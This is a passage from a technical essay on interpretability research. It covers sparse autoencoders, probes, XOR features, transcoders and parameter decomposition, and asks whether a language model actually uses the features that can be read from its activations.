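An SAE can reach a low loss without finding the right features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies and correlations. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the vectors well by exploiting small accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only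 7–9% of the true features. These results support the view that learning the dictionary is the harder problem.

### Probes on the latents of real models

For a real language model, we can't compare latents with the true features, but we can check whether they make a better basis for probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with eight text-classification datasets covering, for example, occupations, product reviews and programming languages. The table gives the average accuracy of a linear classifier on three kinds of input:

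| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| activation vectors | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| latents from the alternating method | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the alternating method beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. It beat the probe on activation vectors on six of them, but by less than 0.4 points each time. This ranking of the three methods is what we would expect from the artificial data with few features. However, the researchers did not deliberately hold out any combinations from training to test on, and they note that no public benchmark for language models does this. With Marks's texts, researchers could run a small version of such a test by training the dictionary and the probe on three of the four combinations of has_alice and has_not, then testing them on the fourth.

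In the largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with two classes each. They trained each SAE probe, a linear classifier, on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes. To judge whether these probes were useful, they chose the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the two choices on test data.

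With plenty of balanced data from Gemma-2-9B, making SAE probes available as an option slightly lowered the average result. The SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when there were few training examples or when one class was rare. Wrong labels in the training data make validation scores unreliable, so for that case Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

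Their test with altered texts comes closest to compositional generalisation. They trained probes on eight tasks, then altered the test texts, for instance by changing the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often degraded more than logistic regression on the activation vectors. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", another language model ranked eight of the selected latents by relevance, placing one for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another. Irrelevant latents therefore explain part of the failure. The rest could come from the encoder, the dictionary, or the model representing the concept differently in the altered texts.

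Later comparisons have not reversed this result. In *SwordBench* (2026), which covers image models, classifiers on SAE latents consistently did worse than linear probes on the activation vectors. The best linear probes were about as accurate as more flexible non-linear ones. We would expect this if non-linear boundaries rarely matter on familiar data, but it does not show how the probes would handle new combinations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason to doubt probing scores in general, because SAEs with partly random components scored 0.69 on probing with a few latents, almost as high as the 0.72 of fully trained ones.

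Known concepts may make the dictionary easier to learn. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes in advance which concepts are active in each prompt and learns only the decoder. The researchers report that the method generalises to new combinations of concepts in the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. Fixing the active concepts also removes the inference problem during training, but it requires a list of the concepts that an SAE is supposed to discover.

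### Dictionaries with terms for pairs

Even a perfect dictionary of basic features leaves out the interactions between them. Several newer designs represent pairs explicitly.

*PolySAE* (2026) keeps a linear encoder but adds products of latent values to the decoder. The latents for a and b can then stay separate, while the decoder supplies the interaction ab. A separate vector for every pair would require far too many weights, since 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs. *PolySAE* therefore computes the products in a small subspace that all latents share. With a 100-dimensional subspace and activation vectors of length 4,096, such a decoder would need about 100 × (16,384 + 4,096) extra weights, or 0.015 per pair. So few weights can't describe every interaction independently. The decoder also produces interactions for pairs that never occurred in training, and these may or may not be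 right.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds the pairs into the latents instead. Its encoder computes two short lists of values and, for each pair of a value p from the first list and q from the second, produces a latent equal to √(pq). The latent is active only when both values are, so it works like an AND. Two lists of 32 give 1,024 latents from 64 sets of encoder weights. But each latent has its own decoder direction, which training never adjusts if the pair never occurs, so the encoder can detect a new combination that the decoder can't reconstruct.

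In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and Gauderis, 2026), each latent is a quadratic function of the activation vector. The simplest kind multiplies two linear readings. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that such a latent has the same value at x and −x. XOR is similarly unchanged when both of its inputs are flipped. If true is +1 and false is −1, XOR is the product of the readings for a and b with the sign reversed.

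| Design | Weights per pair, for vectors of length 4,096 | Way to obtain a⊕b |
|---|---|---|
| matching pursuit | none beyond those for a and b | calculate it from the latents for a and b |
| polynomial decoder, 100 shared dimensions | about 0.015 | calculate it from the latents for a and b |
| factorised latents, two lists of 32 | about 4,350 | add the latents for "a without b" and "b without a" |
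| bilinear latents | about 8,200 | read one latent |

No published work appears to have tested any of these designs on XORs of unrelated features. The results would be hardest to interpret for bilinear latents, because a bilinear latent can compute the XOR itself, as an SAE's encoder can. A polynomial decoder's product term lowers the reconstruction error only if the activation vectors contain an interaction, so the size of that term would give some evidence about what the model computed.

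## Can we separate the features a model uses from those that are merely readable?

Marks counted an XOR as represented if an accurate linear probe for it existed, though he would normally also require the model to use it. If most XORs are side effects of other computations, this stricter requirement should remove most of them and keep the few that help the model, such as has_not⊕label, leaving far fewer than 2^N features. This depends on how well we can test whether the model uses a direction, and on whether directions it doesn't use now will stay unused.

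### Comparing a probe with one trained on arbitrary labels

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed label chosen at random. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

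| Probe | Parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe could memorise nearly everything, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first but had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

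The outcome for Marks's data would depend on what we label at random. If we gave each city an arbitrary label, the control task would measure how well the probe memorises cities. Memorising cities can't explain the result for has_alice⊕has_not, because the XOR has opposite values for a statement and its negation. We could instead give an arbitrary label to each of the four combinations of has_alice and has_not. Two of the sixteen possible labellings are the XOR and its negation, and a probe can read the other fourteen from has_alice and has_not alone. If Marks's result holds, the probe would do well on all sixteen, so its selectivity would be close to zero even though the XOR is readable from the activation vectors.

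The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, and the researchers questioned the assumption that activation vectors cannot contain the answers to a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task doesn't resemble natural language.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a feature is readable. The same caution applies to SAE dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with partly random directions or activation patterns scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A latent that researchers can easily describe may therefore be unrelated to the model's computation.

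### Removing or reversing an XOR

We can test directly whether the model uses a feature by changing the activation vector x and running the rest of the model. To remove the component of x along a unit vector u, we replace x with x − ⟨u, x⟩u. To shift x along u, we add a multiple of u. We then compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, usually by their KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

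XORs are hard to test by ablation because removing a⊕b may also disturb a and b. Suppose that a moves the activation vector by 10 units and a⊕b moves it by 1 unit, along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.2. Removing the XOR direction then deletes 2 units of the signal from a and 1 unit of the signal from the XOR. If the output changes, we can't tell which loss caused it.

We can avoid this by working with the average activation vectors for the four combinations. Let m₁₀ be the average when a is true and b is false, and so on. The interaction between a and b is

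v = ¼(m₀₀ + m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁)

If the effects of a and b add up, v is zero. Otherwise, we subtract v from each activation vector where a and b have the same value, and add v where they differ. This removes the interaction from the averages without changing the average effect of a or b. Doing this twice reverses the interaction, so later layers receive the opposite XOR.

For has_alice⊕has_not, the experiment could run as follows:

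1. Estimate v from half of Marks's texts, at the final full stop in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B.
2. On the other half, remove and then reverse the interaction. Follow each text with a further sentence, since later tokens may draw on the information at the full stop.
3. Repeat the test with many random vectors of the same length as v, and with shifts of that length along the directions for has_alice and has_not.
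4. Repeat it for has_not⊕label, which should affect whether the model calls the statement true.

The random vectors are necessary because almost any change to the activations affects the output. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared probe directions with random ones and with probes for random labels, and found that these controls differed more in spread than in average. Judging whether the effect of v is unusual would therefore require many random vectors.

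If neither removing nor reversing the XOR has more effect than a random vector, the model probably doesn't use it on these texts. If only reversing it does, later layers may be able to recompute a missing XOR from has_alice and has_not. No published study appears to have run this experiment, so we don't know whether the model uses the best-known example of a supposedly useless XOR.

A large effect would not prove that the model uses the XOR either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention can have the intended effect for the wrong reason. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when the XOR is true and −1 when it is false, but no later layer uses it. Another coordinate is always 0 on real texts but would change the output if it moved. We choose the diagonal direction between the two coordinates, take a text where the XOR is false, and replace its component along the diagonal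 with that of a text where the XOR is true. The coordinates change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate has moved, even though the model never uses the XOR. The vector v avoids this error, apart from noise in the estimate, because it contains only differences that occur between real texts, whereas a direction chosen for its effect on the output can contain others.

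Salience also doesn't show that a model uses a feature. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) tested the direction along which GPT-2 small's activations varied most before layer 10, by replacing the component along it with the component from another text at every position except the first. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 principal components. The most salient direction therefore had almost no effect on the output at those positions, and a faint XOR could in principle matter more.

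Testing XORs one at a time is also slow. With 1,000 basic features and 100 texts per test, removing each pairwise XOR in turn would take about 50 million runs of the model. Researchers have therefore tried to train the dictionary to account for which features the model uses.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". The first kind describes statistical patterns in the activation vectors, while the second plays a part in the model's computations. An XOR that can be read from the activations but that the model doesn't use is an example of the first kind.

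A reader replied that the activations alone can sometimes show that they are made up of independent parts, such as a colour and a shape. But later layers might still treat "blue square" as a single unit, and the activations at one layer don't show whether they do. When the reader said that the post contained no conclusive argument, Chughtai and Bushnaq's side agreed and pointed to the "may" in the title. Their argument shows that activations alone don't determine which features a model uses, but a method could still find the right ones if the model happens to use the most prominent features.

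Braun and colleagues changed what the SAE has to preserve. Instead of comparing the reconstruction with the original activation vector, they passed it through the remaining layers and penalised the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original output. They kept the sparsity penalty and left the model's weights unchanged. In a second version, the reconstruction also had to produce similar activations at all later layers. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts:

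| What the SAE has to preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in the dictionary that are ever active | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents for the same quality of prediction, so many of its latents must describe things that matter little to the output. It also divided features more finely. One group of its latents covered "led by", "killed by", "posted by" and other uses of "by", whereas the corresponding latents in the third SAE activated on "by" or "from" in many different contexts.

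With the new loss, an interaction's size no longer directly determines whether it gets its own latent. A latent for an XOR can help only if the output depends on that XOR, however faint or salient it is. The new loss therefore helps to exclude unused XORs, but it still favours merged latents because it keeps the sparsity penalty.

An SAE trained to preserve only the output can also reach the right output through computations that the original model doesn't use, for instance by moving the activations in a way that later layers respond to but never normally encounter. Braun and colleagues found signs of this in their output-only SAE, which reproduced the later activations poorly and learned quite different latents when trained again from a different random seed. Requiring similar later activations largely fixed both problems, but it also rewards the SAE for preserving an unused XOR that persists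 into later layers.

Inserting each of the three SAEs raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.14 to between 3.26 and 3.28. An XOR with a small effect on the output could be part of what they missed. Whether a feature counts as used also depends on how often the model needs it in the training texts. If the model needs a feature in only one text in a million, leaving it out adds almost nothing to the average loss.

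### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model gets from one layer's features to the next. *Transcoders* aim to describe that too. They take the input to an MLP, the part of a layer where neurons apply their non-linear steps, and learn to predict its output, so each latent represents a small piece of computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, to study an 18-layer language model.

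Researchers summarise the computation on a single prompt in an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how to calculate the links by holding the attention patterns and the other non-linear steps fixed at their values for the prompt, which makes the effect of one node on another linear. The strength of a link is then the source's activation times a fixed weight. For example, a latent with an activation of 2 contributes 0.6 to another latent if the weight between them is 0.3. Researchers delete the weakest links to make the graph readable.

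If an XOR latent had no path to any output token, we would have some evidence that the model didn't use it on that prompt. But the links in one graph add up, so they can't show that the effect of "Alice" depends on "not". To show that, we would have to compare the graphs for all four combinations.

The graph also includes the transcoders' errors as separate nodes, each equal to the difference between an MLP's output and its transcoder's prediction (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). An error node has links to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so the graph shows that the error affected the output but not where it came from. If a transcoder fails to learn an interaction that the model uses, that interaction ends up in an error node.

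### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, because they determine what the model can do with its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components so that each input needs only a few. Singular value decomposition, the best-known way to split a single weight matrix, can't do this when features are in superposition, because it gives no more parts than the matrix has rows or columns and treats each layer separately.

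The original method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical and recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks more accurately. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to small transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied another version to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

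Their method works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple subcomponents. Each one takes the inner product of the activation vector with one direction and writes the result along another.
2. Train a second network to estimate the *causal importance* of every subcomponent at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed in full).
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a factor between its causal importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 can thus be switched off completely, partly or not at all.
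4. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the output stays the same for random factors and for the most damaging factors that a search can find. At the same time, penalise high importance values.

The fourth step requires that we can switch off the unneeded subcomponents in any combination. Suppose one subcomponent raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount. Switching off both changes nothing, but switching off either one does, so the method counts both as used. The requirement also excludes a useless solution with a separate component for every text, each built to give the right output for that text alone, much like an SAE with a latent for every activation vector. The solution fails because the components for other texts would ruin the output as soon as they were partly switched on.

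This approach also distinguishes features that are readable from those the model uses. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate both how strongly the activation vector drives each subcomponent and how causally important that subcomponent is. They expect more subcomponents to be strongly driven than to be causally important, because superposition makes directions overlap. A subcomponent that responds to has_alice⊕has_not would have a causal importance of zero if its response never affected the output.

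The researchers allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only 9,972, and an average of 205 at any one token. That is few enough to study, but the description is incomplete. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents switched on, but between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones, depending on how the researchers chose them. The original model had already reached losses in that range after 8–12% of its training.

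The guarantee about combinations is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging factors, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore have a very large joint effect. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a search can always exploit small amounts of noise in otherwise inactive circuits. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it should cover the interventions researchers intend to make.

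The comparison with transcoders is encouraging but not decisive. When each method used its standard training loss, the decomposition harmed the model's predictions less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. Training the methods for the same objectives removed this advantage, although the decomposition still performed better on tests that differed from its training.

### Why the weights limit what a model can use

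Adler and Shavit's limit on how many chosen ANDs a network can compute comes from how much information its weights can hold, and the same reasoning applies to parities. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 28 million weights, excluding those that convert tokens to vectors and back. At 16 bits each, these weights hold at most about 448 million bits. Specifying an arbitrary parity over a subset of 1,000 features takes 1,000 bits, one per feature to record whether it is included. The weights could therefore single out at most about 448,000 of the 2^1000 possible parities.

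This limit doesn't apply to features that are merely readable, because a probe has its own weights. A test of use would therefore rule out exponentially many separately used features, even if every parity were somehow readable, but it wouldn't rule out quadratically many. Specifying one pair among 1,000 features takes only 19 bits, so the weights have enough capacity to treat all 499,500 pairwise XORs separately. Whether a model does so depends on what training rewards.

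Mechanisms may be hard to isolate even if their number is limited. Parameter decomposition works only if each input needs a small part of the network, but in *Compressed Computation* every neuron contributes to every output. Even when Newgas provided one neuron for each pair of inputs, training did not produce separate circuits. We can't remove the AND of v₁ and v₂ by cutting out a group of neurons without affecting the other pairs.

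His circuit is less of an obstacle if we split the first layer by input instead of by neuron. Each of the 100 inputs has its own weights to the neurons, and a false input contributes nothing. When three inputs are true, we need only their three parts and can switch off any combination of the other 97. None of the parts corresponds to an XOR, so the split recovers the basic features. But it leaves out how the neurons combine them, which is where the ANDs and the readable XORs come from. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. They graph how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them, and have only begun to study what happens in the non-linear steps.

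### When an unused direction comes into use

A test of whether a model uses a feature only covers the weights and inputs tested. Even if has_alice⊕has_not has no effect on the output for Marks's statements, it might have one in a different kind of text. This would be likely if, as Gwern suggests, models compute many functions in advance. We could test it by prompting the model with several statements, each labelled according to the XOR, and asking it to label a new one. If it succeeds, we can remove the interaction at layer 14 and see whether its answers get worse.

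Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can also make the model use a direction it didn't use before. Since the XOR is already readable, the model doesn't need another non-linear step to compute it. Fine-tuning only has to change one weight matrix, by adding a simple component that reads the XOR direction and writes to a direction that affects the output. In LLaMA-2-13B, this component is defined by two lists of 5,120 numbers, while the whole model has 13 billion parameters.

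Bushnaq and colleagues made a change of about this size by hand. They found a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons and replaced the direction it wrote to, which made the model more likely to complete them as surprised faces. They chose this case because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better. Still, changing only one subcomponent gave an existing signal a new effect.

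Researchers who discard every unused XOR would therefore have to test again after fine-tuning and whenever the model is given a new kind of input. If they want to detect rare behaviour, such as a response to one unusual combination of features, their test texts may not contain that combination. A list of readable XORs is still useful here, because the model could start to use those combinations after only a small change in its weights.
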